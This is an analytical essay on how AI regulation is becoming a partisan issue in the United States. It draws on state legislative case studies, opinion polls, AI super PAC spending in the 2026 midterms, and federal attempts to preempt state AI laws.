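Voters often learn which side they are on from politicians, who must first take sides themselves. *How New Issues Become Polarized* (Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff, 2026) studies whether and how politicians took sides on AI in American state legislatures between 2019 and 2022, when the issue was new enough that neither party had a fixed position. It proposes four "partisan triggers", which are features of a policy dispute that set off existing party loyalties.

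The way legislators define the problem can trigger partisan division. Describing an algorithm as impossible to inspect gives them a new problem with no party history, while describing it as a source of racial discrimination returns them to an old argument in which everyone already has a position. The policy tool can also trigger division, since Republicans accept a duty to notify people more easily than a new agency with inspectors. So can the participants, because a hearing that sets civil rights groups against business associations looks familiar to both parties.

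The remaining trigger is the policy subsystem the bill falls under, meaning the committees, agencies, lobbies and habitual arguments around one area of policy, such as insurance or criminal justice. AI touches many subsystems, so a bill's supporters have some choice about which one to put it in. Jacobson and colleagues call this subsystem shopping. It resembles venue shopping, which is taking a dispute to whichever court, committee or level of government seems friendliest, but here supporters choose what the bill is about rather than who decides it.

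Idaho's House Bill 118 of 2019 shows how the triggers work together. It dealt with pretrial risk assessment software, which scores defendants to help judges decide whom to release before trial. The original bill required proof that such tools were free of bias, and its supporters told a House committee that the algorithms opened the door to racial bias. One representative denied that there was any such bias. A lawyer speaking for the state's criminal defence attorneys also opposed the bill, saying that cash bail was already unfair to people without money and that the bill would block a real reform over a theoretical problem.

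The bill's sponsor, a Republican named Chaney, then changed his argument. He said the main problem was that nobody could know how much weight the software gave to each factor. Jeff Clayton of the American Bail Coalition, which represents companies that insure bail, urged the committee to secure transparency even if it could do nothing about bias. A witness from the American Civil Liberties Union described a 2017 lawsuit over Idaho's use of algorithms in decisions about Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. This testimony interested some legislators who had opposed the bill, because it turned a dispute about criminal justice into one about how the state uses technology on its citizens.

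The bill narrowly passed the committee. Legislators then removed the requirement to prove the tools were free of bias but kept the requirement to open all documents about them to public inspection, with no exception for trade secrets. The legislature, which had a large Republican majority, passed the bill unanimously.

By then, every trigger had changed. The problem was secrecy instead of race, the remedy was disclosure instead of certification, and the subject was government technology instead of bail. The most active lobby was the bail insurers, who wanted regulation because they lose customers when judges release people without bail. But agreement meant that people mainly concerned about racial bias lost the part of the bill they cared about most. The final law did not stop a biased tool from being used as long as its documents were public.

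Two Colorado bills on AI divided the parties to different degrees. In 2021 the legislature debated a bill on discrimination by algorithms that set insurance prices. Ten insurance associations and two chambers of commerce were among the opponents, twelve civil rights, consumer and economic justice groups spoke in favour, and no academics testified. The bill passed on a party-line vote. A year later, a bill to pause police and school purchases of facial recognition won some Republican votes. Six academics supported it, and the only witnesses against it came from a security industry association and Clearview AI, a facial recognition company.

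The facial recognition bill was stricter, yet it was the insurance bill that split the parties, even though it only required companies to test and report on themselves and had no means of enforcement. A mild policy tool is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for agreement. But the two bills also differed in nearly everything else, including the problem, the witnesses and the policy area, so the comparison can't establish which difference mattered. The study also covers only bills that became law. If partisan triggers stopped other bills in committee, the strongest examples would be missing.

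In Illinois, the parties agreed on a light regulation of AI in hiring but began to disagree when legislators considered strengthening it. A 2019 law required employers to notify applicants and get their consent before using AI to assess video interviews. It went through committee without debate or witnesses. In 2021, legislators considered an amendment that would make employers report the race and ethnicity of applicants and hires if they relied on AI alone to choose whom to interview. A Republican representative spoke in favor, calling it "dipping our toe in the water", but a small group of his colleagues voted against it. Jacobson and colleagues suspect that the earlier agreement was a "pseudo-consensus", in which Democrats took what they could get as a first step and Republicans accepted a light rule that might prevent a stricter one.

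Their survey of legislators suggests the same thing but is much weaker evidence. They emailed all 7,355 state legislators they could reach at the end of 2021, and 129 offices (about 2%) replied. Republicans made up 65% of the sample, compared with 54% of legislators. Only about 43 respondents were Democrats, and even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 15 points, so small differences between the parties mean nothing. Those who replied were also probably more interested in AI than their colleagues.

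The legislators agreed that there was a problem but were divided over what government should do about it, especially where guns or police were involved. Sixty-five per cent of all respondents wanted to start regulating AI immediately, with no significant difference between the parties. However, 67% of Democrats preferred formal government regulation, compared with 38% of Republicans. On police use of AI, 51% of Democrats and 18% of Republicans thought the risks outweighed the benefits. On recommendation systems, such as those on social media, the figures were 53% and 48%.

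A question about "guardrails" encourages the same kind of agreement, because each respondent can imagine the rule they would like. Support for mandatory testing before release is harder to dismiss, because companies could not avoid that duty, and the AI Policy Institute found 72% in favour in each party. The parties might have differed if the question had included which agency would do the testing and its budget.

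Surveys of American local officials from 2022 and 2023 also show that party positions on AI were not yet fixed. Democrats supported regulation more strongly and consistently, but Republican officials moved towards majority support between the two years, after ChatGPT was released. Jacobson and colleagues think this period is ending as lobbying becomes better organised and AI bills get tied to subjects already associated with one party. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, which gave Republicans a clear cue from a party leader.

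### Who people expect to win and lose

Voters may also divide over AI without politicians prompting them, if they disagree about whom it will hurt. *The Potential for Political Backlash Against AI* (Borwein, Magistro and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 6,056 Americans and Canadians about AI's effects on prices, product quality, wages and jobs. It uses latent class analysis, a statistical method, to group respondents by the pattern of their answers rather than by age or income.

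*Mapping the Mindsets* (Magistro, 2026) identifies four groups of people by their views on AI. Complementers think AI will make workers more capable, and Substituters think it will replace them. Skeptics doubt that it will do what its makers promise, and Uncertains don't know. People who saw AI as a threat preferred policies that delay job losses over ones that help workers adapt. These beliefs also correlated with how people voted, so Borwein and colleagues concluded that politicians could easily use these divisions to their advantage.

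They may be right, but Substituters do not hold the usual opinions of either American party. Magistro reports that they were more likely to support taxes on automation and heavy regulation of AI, which sound left-wing, but also restrictions on immigration, which sound right-wing. A politician from either party could appeal to them by promising to protect workers from cheaper competition from software or from abroad. The team did its fieldwork in November 2023, when Republicans were still more worried than Democrats in Pew's polling. The link between beliefs and party may have reversed since then, and Magistro and two colleagues have begun a two-year project to track how the beliefs change.

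The gap between politicians and the people they represent may matter as much as the gap between parties. *Causal Beliefs about the Economic Effects of AI* compares 1,100 local politicians in Canada with 5,510 of their constituents. The politicians mostly expected AI to help workers and favoured long-term policies, while constituents were more likely to expect it to replace workers and wanted protection from short-term harm. If American politicians hold similar views, leaders of both parties could disappoint voters who want that protection.

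### Neither party has one position

Party leaders can only send clear cues if they agree, and in 2026 Republican leaders disagreed about AI. In *Voters give edge to GOP over Dems on AI*, Rothschild (2026) describes Trump's approach as "all-gas, no-brakes" and those of other Republicans as more nuanced. Senators Josh Hawley and Marsha Blackburn and Governor Ron DeSantis have all voiced serious worries about AI. Some in the party back the industry, partly to beat China, while populists distrust large technology companies and social conservatives worry about what chatbots do to children and families.

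*The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, from the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative research group, shows how bitter the split can be. It criticizes Republican leaders for twice trying to "jam" a ban on state AI laws into must-pass bills, and it describes David Sacks, then Trump's chief adviser on AI, as a billionaire AI investor. This is the language of populists attacking a corporate elite, in this case one within their own party.

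Republican voters are also divided, though not quite as this account would predict. In the Annenberg survey, 58% of them said the government had done too little to regulate AI, 31% said it had done about the right amount and only 9% said too much. So most disagreed with their president's approach. Yet Fox News found that Republicans who identify with Trump's MAGA movement were slightly more favourable to AI than Republicans in general (57% against 53%). If populist distrust of technology companies were the main influence on this group, it should have been less favourable. Loyalty to Trump may matter more, although a four-point difference between overlapping groups is weak evidence for this.

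Democrats also lack a common position on AI. In February, Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reported that Democratic governors who had championed AI were "in fast retreat". Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who caucuses with the Democrats, has warned of existential risk, while others on the left think AI is overhyped and see talk of extinction as free advertising for AI companies. Both camps dislike the industry, but they would write different laws, because people who expect AI to fail have no reason to prepare for a system that escapes human control.

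Voters are divided over which party is better on AI. Rothschild reports that Republicans led 42% to 40% in a New York Times/Siena poll, well within the margin of error, although Democrats led on every other issue it covered. Republicans were 15 points ahead among people aged 45 to 64 but 32 points behind among those under 30. A week later, Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found a significant Democratic advantage. Labow reports that 23% chose the Democrats and 21% the Republicans in a poll that let people choose neither party. Only about half of each party's supporters thought their party was better on AI. Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah, told the Associated Press that she was frustrated with Trump's opposition to regulation but doubted Democrats would do better.

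### Is AI following climate change?

People who fear that AI will become a partisan issue usually have climate change in mind, which did not begin as one. In 1988 George H. W. Bush, the Republican candidate for president, promised to use the power of the White House against the greenhouse effect. As late as 1997, Republicans and Democrats were about equally likely to tell Gallup that the effects of global warming had already begun. By 2008 the gap between them was more than 30 percentage points.

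Democrats and Republicans had started to divide over climate change by the end of 1997, when President Clinton's administration campaigned for the Kyoto Protocol, the treaty to cut greenhouse gases. Jon Krosnick and colleagues surveyed Americans before and after that campaign. Opinion overall hardly moved, but strong Democrats and strong Republicans drew apart, because the campaign persuaded only Clinton's own side. Over the same years, fossil fuel companies and groups they funded worked to cast doubt on the science. The proposed remedies, mostly regulation, taxes and treaties, also suited Democrats better than Republicans.

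Several of these conditions also apply to AI. As with climate change, the remedies are rules for a rich industry and agreements between countries. One party's president has taken the industry's side, and the other party's voters have become more worried. Appeals to universal values may not keep AI from becoming partisan, since climate change became partisan despite the broad appeal of saving the planet. Campaigners can't count on disagreements within each party to prevent it either. John McCain, the Republican nominee in 2008, supported a cap on carbon emissions, but by then his party's voters had already moved far from the Democrats on climate change.

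AI differs from climate change in that most Republicans accept that there is a problem. The climate dispute came to be about whether warming was happening and whether people caused it. On AI, more than eight in ten supporters of each party see some risk to society, and they disagree about how large it is and what to do. Republicans also have their own reasons to object to AI, such as concern about jobs and children, so they can do so without siding with environmentalists. The environment is the subject most likely to divide the parties, but even there, *Americans are more concerned about the environmental impacts of AI*, from the University of Chicago's energy policy institute (EPIC), reports a gap of 13 points on AI, the smallest for any industry in its poll.

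Opponents of AI rules can point to real disagreement among experts, an advantage that opponents of climate policy lacked. Climate scientists overwhelmingly agreed that people were warming the planet, so the fossil fuel industry had to manufacture doubt. AI researchers disagree about how likely humans are to lose control of AI, so a politician who wants to dismiss the danger can quote a respected scientist.

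The most important question is whether the new partisan gaps reflect attitudes to AI or to Trump. Climate opinion stayed divided under presidents of both parties because doubting or accepting the problem had become part of being a Republican or a Democrat. Confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI, by contrast, has so far been higher among supporters of the president's party. If a Democrat took office in 2029 and Republicans again became the more suspicious party, the polarisation over AI would be shallow, like that over trust in government. If Republicans instead still thought the risks minor while a Democratic president warned about them, AI would have become polarised in the same way as climate change.

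### Keeping AI out of the party fight

AI safety campaigners have proposed several ways to keep AI from becoming a partisan issue. One is to find sponsors from both parties for every bill and give each party reasons that its members already care about. This seems to help only up to a point, since some Republicans in Illinois voted against the 2021 amendment even though a fellow Republican had argued for it.

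They also want a wider range of people to speak about the risks. Experts from both parties could sign joint statements, and organisations could brief conservative and liberal journalists at the same time. Standard safety tests and a confidential system for reporting incidents, like the one in aviation, would give politicians a common set of facts. Research by Jacobson and colleagues partly supports this approach. Legislators of both parties ranked academics second among seven groups to consult on AI's ethical and social effects, and academics were the largest group of witnesses for Colorado's facial recognition bill. But Republican legislators rated the views of private companies far more highly than Democrats did, so a trade association whose members stand to lose business to AI might persuade them more than an academic would.

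The advice to keep a distance from culture-war disputes is more contentious. Many Americans associate research on algorithmic bias with the left, so some campaigners suggest that AI safety groups should neither merge with those researchers nor attack them. Others go further and argue that anyone working on existential risk should support only one cause in public. They compare the movement to an astronomer who warns that an asteroid may strike in 2035 and spends her spare time arguing online about housing rules. Listeners would wonder how seriously she took the asteroid, and those who disagreed with her about housing would have a reason to ignore her. On this view, campaigners have to talk about chip exports, liability and treaties because these are what AI policy consists of, but they should keep quiet about immigration and the Middle East.

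Critics on the left reply that by avoiding the left, the AI safety movement has already lost the allies most suspicious of commercial motives, and that many of its members went to work for the companies whose race to build AI they now deplore. These critics also think that AI could harm people by concentrating power in a few hands long before it escapes anyone's control, so they see wariness about power as part of the cause, not a distraction from it. Staying on good terms with the right also means courting politicians who, in the critics' view, want to speed up both the industry and its military uses.

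Defenders of a cross-party approach answer that Republicans will hold the presidency until at least January 2029, so anyone who expects dangerous systems before then needs Republican votes. They add that much of the left doubts AI will ever be powerful enough to be dangerous, which makes the left an awkward partner for people whose whole argument depends on AI becoming that powerful. Both points are reasonable, but the second is weaker than it was because voters on the left are now the most likely to call the risks very serious.

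The disagreement arises partly because campaigners want different laws. A bill requiring companies to test models before release can leave out race and policing and lose little. But a bill to stop biased software from deciding who goes to jail has to address these contentious subjects because they are its main concern, as the Idaho case shows. People worried about discrimination would therefore have to give up much more to avoid partisan triggers than people worried about extinction, which helps explain why the two groups receive this advice so differently.

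The proposals also assume that campaigners have more influence over the parties than they probably do. Activists who talked about too many causes may have made climate change a little more partisan, but presidents and fossil fuel companies did far more. Trump did not need activists to take positions on unrelated issues such as housing before he attacked AI "doomers". Some campaigners think it is safest to keep AI from becoming a salient issue, so that party leaders have no reason to pick sides. Data centres have made that difficult, as have the companies and donors now spending on elections. These companies and donors can tie AI to a party even if AI's critics stay out of politics.

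## How does political money affect what the public hears about AI?

The biggest AI donors in the 2026 American elections paid for advertisements supporting both Republicans and Democrats, rather than trying to tie AI to one party. Most of these advertisements did not mention AI. If the money changed public debate, it probably did so mainly by changing what politicians were willing to say.

Much of the political money went through super PACs, which are US political committees that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but cannot give to candidates. Two networks of super PACs dominated the spending, one opposed to strict AI regulation and one in favour of more regulation.

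### The two networks

Leading the Future, a super PAC network, launched in August 2025 with more than $100 million. Fortune (2025) reported that it would support friendly politicians in both parties and oppose those it saw as holding back the AI industry. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave $25 million each, as Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, are also among the largest donors. By April 2026 the network had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

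The main committee passes most of its money to two others, Think Big, which supports Democrats, and American Mission, which supports Republicans. Each had received about $20 million by the time Koltai (2026) examined the network for the investigative group Bellingcat in *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs*. A sister non-profit, Build American AI, runs ads about AI policy itself. It does not have to disclose its donors, according to Citation Needed, a newsletter that tracks technology money in politics.

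Leading the Future wants light regulation and a single national rulebook that overrides state laws. The Washington Post's *Super PAC aims to drown out AI critics in US midterms* (2025) said the group also aims, in the newspaper's words, "to quash a philosophical debate" over whether AI might overpower humanity. The group's leaders, Zac Moffatt and Josh Vlasto, say they want to promote what AI can do for workers and communities.

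Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, launched some months later to counter Leading the Future. It also has one super PAC for each party, called Jobs and Democracy and Defending Our Values. Anthropic has given $40 million to Public First's non-profit arm, Public First Action, according to Koltai, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave the network $1 million. Sledge (2026) reports in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* that Anthropic barred the non-profit from using the company's money on elections. This condition may matter less than it seems, because a gift that pays for policy work can free other donors' money for campaigns.

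WYSU (2026) reported that Anthropic said it did not want to "sit on the sidelines" while others shaped AI policy. Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by the end of June, including $20 million in ten days, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Its organisers attributed the surge to anger at the other network's attacks on candidates who favour regulation.

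Public First says it spent more than $63 million, but that figure must include more than campaign spending on seats in Congress. Stan reports that all AI super PACs together spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. Leading the Future accounts for more than $33 million of that, if we add the $23.5 million WYSU reports for the period to June and the roughly $10 million the group spent in the general election. That leaves at most about $45 million for Public First.

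### Rewards and punishments

Leading the Future copied its method from Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's super PAC network, and the two share a strategist. Sledge describes the method as building up a huge fund, then spending it to support allies in both parties and oppose candidates who want rules the industry dislikes.

Political money can affect even politicians who neither receive it nor are attacked with it. Suppose a member of Congress is considering a bill to make companies test their models before release. If she expects the bill to bring several million dollars of hostile advertising at the next election, she may work on something else. There is then no hearing, vote or news story, so voters don't learn that there was an issue to debate.

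The threat of super PAC spending works only if politicians believe that the money decides elections, so super PACs have a reason to claim credit for defeats. When Senator Sherrod Brown of Ohio lost his seat in 2024, the super PAC Fairshake announced that he was leaving "thanks to our efforts". Brian Armstrong, the head of the crypto exchange Coinbase, said that opposing crypto was a good way to end a career. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, argues that much of the super PACs' leverage in Congress comes from politicians' fear that the money could defeat them.

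The AI industry's main target was Alex Bores, a New York state assemblyman who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. He sought the Democratic nomination for Congress in New York's 12th District. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million trying to defeat him, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores finished second in the June primary.

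Bores's defeat is not clear evidence that attacking safety advocates works. The winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety, and the networks spent more supporting Bores than opposing him. A commentator quoted in Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) noted that Leading the Future did not celebrate the result, and thought the group knew it was not responsible. Bores told Sledge that the spending had "really served to elevate the issue of AI". He had reason to look for consolation after losing, but an expensive fight over an AI law is likely to make AI more prominent, at least locally.

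There is little direct evidence that the threat has silenced anyone. *The Influence Machine*, an online essay, cites a post on the forum LessWrong whose author had heard from contacts in Washington that members of Congress were being advised not to take pro-safety positions. This claim is anonymous and third-hand, though plausible, since the threat is meant to discourage such positions. A better test would compare how often members sponsored AI safety bills before and after August 2025, adjusting for growing interest in AI generally.

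Some politicians instead campaigned against the money. Doug Fiefia, a Republican in Utah, had resisted White House pressure to drop an AI transparency bill. He criticised AI super PACs and "tech oligarch" money during his campaign for the state senate, and won, Axios reported. His case shows that a candidate can defy the White House and AI donors and still win a state race. A member of Congress whose seat is in doubt might be more cautious.

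Donors reward candidates more often than they punish them, but the rewards get less attention. CNBC reported that of the 28 candidates Leading the Future had backed, 25 had won their primaries, one had lost, and two had not yet had their primaries. Many of the winners would probably have won without the help, but they may still be grateful for it and may take the donor's call when a bill comes up.

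### What the advertisements were about

A voter could see a great deal of advertising from the AI industry's super PACs without learning that AI was at stake. In Utah, Think Big promoted the Democrat Ben McAdams as someone who had fought Trump's MAGA movement. In Texas, American Mission promoted the Republican Chris Gober as a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future paid for both advertisements, and neither mentioned AI. Public First's super PACs also left AI out of their Texas advertisements for the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and the Democrat Colin Allred.

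Most of the two networks' advertisements did not mention AI. Koltai, who analysed more than 300 online video campaigns, found that the networks' advertisements often left it out entirely, and ArcaMax reported in the summer that both networks had "largely shied away" from the subject. These findings do not give a percentage, and any figure would depend on what counts as a mention. For example, American Mission spent about $372,000 to show one Gober advertisement that referred to technology investment to "defeat China" but did not explicitly mention AI, according to the Texas Tribune (2026).

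The simplest reason for this silence is that super PACs advertise to win seats. Polls on issue priorities show that few voters choose a candidate because of AI, so an advertisement about Trump or the cost of living will usually persuade more people. The industry's side also had reason to avoid the subject because a message in favour of AI would have been unpopular. Most voters share Public First's position, so if it also avoided AI, its strategists probably thought the issue would sway few votes.

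Candidates and other groups talked about AI much more, usually by attacking data centres. NPR's *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) found that campaigns and outside groups spent more than $45 million between January and August on advertisements that mentioned data centres. The two parties spent almost the same amount and made largely the same argument, that data centres get too many tax breaks and push up electricity bills. Democrats ran 127 of these advertisements and Republicans ran 67. *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026) reported that spending on the data centre "ad war" had reached $173 million by the end of October.

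Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and gubernatorial races with Democratic advertisements on AI or the power of technology companies. These advertisements cost around $60 million. The report found only two Democratic advertisements from 2020 to 2024 that mentioned "Big Tech". Tech Oversight, which campaigns against the large technology companies, argues that so many campaigns would not have paid for this message unless their own testing showed that it worked. The spending is some evidence that the message works, though campaigns also copy one another. The advertising totals use different definitions and periods, so they should not be added together.

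Most of what voters heard about AI in these campaigns was therefore about money and corruption. Tech Oversight found some candidates who warned of AI's dangers or linked it to denied health insurance claims, but the most common themes were the cost of living and the industry's influence in Washington. Loss of human control, the risk that had originally divided the donors, featured little in the advertising.

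### What happened in November

AI and cryptocurrency super PACs spent about $250 million on the 2026 elections, with about $170 million coming from cryptocurrency and $79 million from AI. Reports of their failure often combine the two. *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) found that the side the super PACs backed had lost nine of the first twelve competitive races decided. The super PACs had spent $74.7 million on the losing side of those twelve races and $28.3 million on the winning side.

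Nearly all the money spent on the losing side was for cryptocurrency. Fairshake and its allies spent more than $64 million of it in the Ohio Senate race, trying to stop Brown from returning to the Senate, but he won. The table uses White's figures to show the AI money in the twelve races separately. Alliance for a Better Future is a conservative AI group, and the Guardrails Alliance describes itself as workers and activists who want stronger regulation. You Can Push Back gets its money from the cryptocurrency billionaire Chris Larsen but concentrates on AI regulation.

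| Race | AI group and amount | Purpose | Result for that side in November |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Carolina Senate | Leading the Future, nearly $4.1 million | For Darline Graham (Republican) | Lost |
| Michigan Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, just over $1 million | For Mike Rogers (Republican) | Lost |
| Alabama 2nd District | Public First, $960,000 | For Rhett Marques (Republican), in the primary | Lost |
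| Maine Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $810,000 | For Susan Collins (Republican) | Lost |
| North Carolina 1st District | Leading the Future, $509,000 | For Laurie Buckhout (Republican), in the primary | Lost |
| Iowa Senate | Alliance for a Better Future, $171,000 | For Ashley Hinson (Republican) | Lost |
| Kansas Senate | AI groups including Alliance for a Better Future, $81,000 | For Roger Marshall (Republican) | Lost |
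| Colorado 8th District | You Can Push Back, $977,000 | For Manny Rutinel (Democrat), in the primary | Won |
| North Carolina 1st District | Guardrails Alliance, $612,000 | Against Buckhout | Won |
| Colorado 8th District | Public First, $600,000 | Against Gabe Evans (Republican) | Won |
| Nebraska Senate | Public First, $263,000 | For Pete Ricketts (Republican), in the primary | Won |

These sums come to about $10 million, of which roughly $7.6 million backed losing candidates. Stan gives a higher figure for South Carolina, $4.8 million, but either way that race accounts for more than half of the money spent on losing candidates. The $10 million is only about an eighth of what AI super PACs spent. Most of the rest went to primaries, including the one Bores lost, or to safe seats. Sledge calculated shortly before the election that only 5% of the super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested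 general election races.

A super PAC can look powerful by backing candidates who are likely to win anyway. White counts a race as competitive if independent analysts rate it a toss-up or say it only leans to one party. Fairshake's candidates won all 74 races in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. The network could still advertise a success rate of about 92%. Leading the Future also spent most of its general election money on safe seats, so a high success rate for its candidates would be equally poor evidence of its influence.

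Sledge's interviewees thought the AI super PACs had avoided close races because they realised how unpopular AI had become. Rick Claypool of Public Citizen, which monitors corporate money in politics, said the companies had underestimated how much people hated data centres. But a group that mainly wants allies in Congress has good reason to back candidates in safe seats in any year, because they tend to stay in office for a long time. Leading the Future also finished with just over $20 million unspent, enough to threaten a politician at the next election.

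Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry's anti-regulatory efforts". OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, attributed Democratic victories partly to anger at data centres.

The losses are weak evidence about AI, however, because all seven losing bets in the table were on Republicans, who lost almost everywhere. Democrats took at least seven Senate seats from them, and NBC projected that Democrats would hold at least 258 House seats, their most since 1993 (Friedman, 2026, *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world*). They won some districts that Trump had carried by double digits (Quarshie, 2026, *Accidental winners from the midterm elections*). Zimmermann (2026), in *Takeaways from the 2026 midterm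 elections*, read the results as a rejection of Trump's agenda, which the Iran war and rising costs had undermined.

South Carolina offers the strongest evidence that AI affected the results. The Democrat, Annie Andrews, called her opponent "Data Center Darline", so voters there heard about AI. But Democrats also won Senate seats in Kansas, where AI groups spent very little, and in Texas, where White lists only cryptocurrency money. If voters had been punishing the AI industry specifically, Republicans backed by Public First should have done better than those backed by Leading the Future. Stan reports that, at least in the closest races, most Republicans backed by either network lost. There are too few of these races to show whether AI made a difference, and nobody has yet compared these candidates with similar Republicans who got no AI money.

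Primaries are more informative because the candidates belong to the same party, so a national swing cannot explain the result. But in the most expensive primary, the Bores race, both finalists favoured AI safety. In July, after most of the primaries, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) concluded that candidates were not clearly winning or losing on AI alone.

### Influence outside election campaigns

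In October 2025, Build American AI planned to spend at least $10 million on public advertising about AI by the spring, according to Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025). It also paid for messages that look less like advertising. Taylor Lorenz reported in WIRED, in a piece excerpted by Tech Oversight (2026), that marketing agencies had offered online creators deals such as $5,000 for a TikTok video presenting China's technological rise as a threat. An employee of the agency running the campaign said the aim was to shift public debate subtly. Viewers who mistake such a video for the creator's own opinion won't know to take the sponsor's interest into account.

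The group also spent heavily on advertising for supporters. Transformer's *How to buy an AI ‘grassroots’ movement* found that the people who signed up seem mostly real, but may have only typed their details into a web page. Build American AI gives them a template letter asking legislators to "clear away unnecessary regulations". Polls show that most voters want more AI rules, so a legislator who receives many of these letters may overestimate how many constituents oppose regulation.

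Technology companies also advertise in their own names. Tech Brew (2026) describes sentimental advertisements about data centres reviving small towns, and similar ones that Amazon funded in Virginia. Lobbying, by contrast, does not need a public audience. Tech Oversight says the industry lobbied for years for the research tax breaks it got in House Republicans' 2025 budget. Few voters probably followed the debate over those tax breaks until Democrats mentioned it in their advertisements.

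In 2025 OpenAI also sent subpoenas, which are orders to hand over documents or give evidence, to at least seven non-profits that had criticised it. The subpoenas were part of its court battle with Elon Musk, who had sued over its plans to become a more conventional company. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the small advocacy group Encode, said that a sheriff's deputy delivered one to his home, and that in it OpenAI requested his private messages about SB 53, a California AI safety bill that Encode supported.

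Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had taken Musk's side in the case and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its critics. Calvin said Encode had no communications with Musk. Questions about Musk's money obviously relate to a lawsuit against him, but it is harder to see why the case required messages about a state bill. Answering a subpoena takes lawyers and time, and a group with a handful of staff has little of either, so the demands could discourage criticism whether or not OpenAI intended that.

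### Who pays for each side of the argument

AI industry leaders want one national standard because a company that offers one model across the country could otherwise face many different sets of state rules. They also fear that a few states will regulate too heavily and in effect decide for everyone. Vlasto told CNBC that Congress should act urgently because the technology is still in its "early innings" but is spreading fast. Supporters add that slow approval causes harms voters rarely see, such as delaying a medicine by years or losing the United States its lead over China.

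They also argue that rich donors are responsible for much of the alarm about AI. Moffatt and Vlasto promised to challenge misinformation from "ideological groups", and others in the industry say that a few philanthropists have made a minority view look like a consensus. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, is the main funder of Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, which has paid for much of the research and advocacy on AI safety. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, has funded many safety groups and was an early investor in Anthropic. In 2025, David Sacks accused Anthropic of spreading fear to get rules that would suit it.

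Funding affects which arguments people hear, but it does not determine whether those arguments are right. Several safety organisations would be much smaller, or would not exist, without these grants. The suspicion about Anthropic is also reasonable, since a large company can meet the cost of safety rules more easily than a small competitor. But donors only partly explain public concern. Most people who worry about AI have never heard of these organisations, and the objections to data centres came largely from nearby residents.

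Critics of the super PACs object to the imbalance of power. The advocacy group Demand Progress launched a website tracking Leading the Future's spending and said voters could now see which candidates the super PAC "is buying", according to Common Dreams. Tech Oversight accuses the companies of bullying politicians and paying influencers because they are losing the argument. "Buying" is too strong a word for most of the candidates, who may have favoured light regulation before the super PAC spent money on them, and it would apply equally to the candidates Public First supported.

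Their objection to secrecy is easier to document. *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules, CLC Alleges* describes a complaint that the Campaign Legal Center made to the Federal Election Commission in May 2026, accusing American Mission and Think Big of paying for goods and services through shell companies to hide how they spent their money. Sledge later reported that Leading the Future's network had sent more than $30 million through new Delaware corporations. A related objection applies to Public First, because the law does not require Public First Action to name its donors.

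## How do governments narrow or widen the debate?

Donors can make politicians reluctant to talk about AI. Governments can shape the debate more directly, because they decide which body will make a rule, what question it will consider and whom it will hear first. Since 2025 the US government has mostly used these powers to move decisions about AI away from the places where residents can most easily take part.

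### Who gets to make AI law in the United States

Preemption is a federal rule that overrides or forbids state laws on the same subject. It matters to public debate because many Americans have a better chance of being heard on AI in their state capital than in Washington. Congressional committees hear the witnesses they invite, while in Colorado and many other states a resident can sign up to speak to legislators before they vote on a bill. The states also have more AI bills to debate. ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026) reported in June that Congress had stalled on AI, while states were examining how chatbots deal with children, how employers use AI and what developers must do to prevent a catastrophe.

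Open hearings do not always draw ordinary residents. Trade associations and advocacy groups dominated the debate over Colorado's insurance bill, and Illinois passed its 2019 law on video interviews without hearing any witnesses in committee. But if a state can't pass AI laws, its residents have little reason to attend hearings on AI.

House Republicans made the first attempt at preemption in May 2025, when they put a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws into a budget bill of about a thousand pages. The bill passed the House by one vote, while few people were discussing the ban. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Republican from Georgia, said afterwards that she hadn't known the ban was there and would have voted no, which would have defeated the bill. Once the ban was widely known, state officials from both parties objected, and the Senate removed it by 99 votes to 1. That margin exaggerates the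 opposition, since even Ted Cruz, the ban's main supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed.

| Date | Attempt | Vote or result |
|---|---|---|
| 22 May 2025 | House passes a budget bill with a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws | 215–214 |
| 1 July 2025 | Senate removes the ban | 99–1 |
| November–December 2025 | House Republicans try to add preemption to the annual defence bill | Leaders leave it out, with no vote |
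| 11 December 2025 | President Trump signs an executive order against state AI laws | No vote needed |
| 20 March 2026 | White House asks Congress for a single national standard | Recommendation only |
| June 2026 | Two House members propose three years of preemption along with federal safety rules | Discussion draft |
| 1 July 2026 | Federal Trade Commission proposes a statement that some state AI laws are already preempted | 2–0 to seek comments |
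| 19 November 2026 | One of the two House members proposes to let stricter state laws stand | Left for the new Congress |

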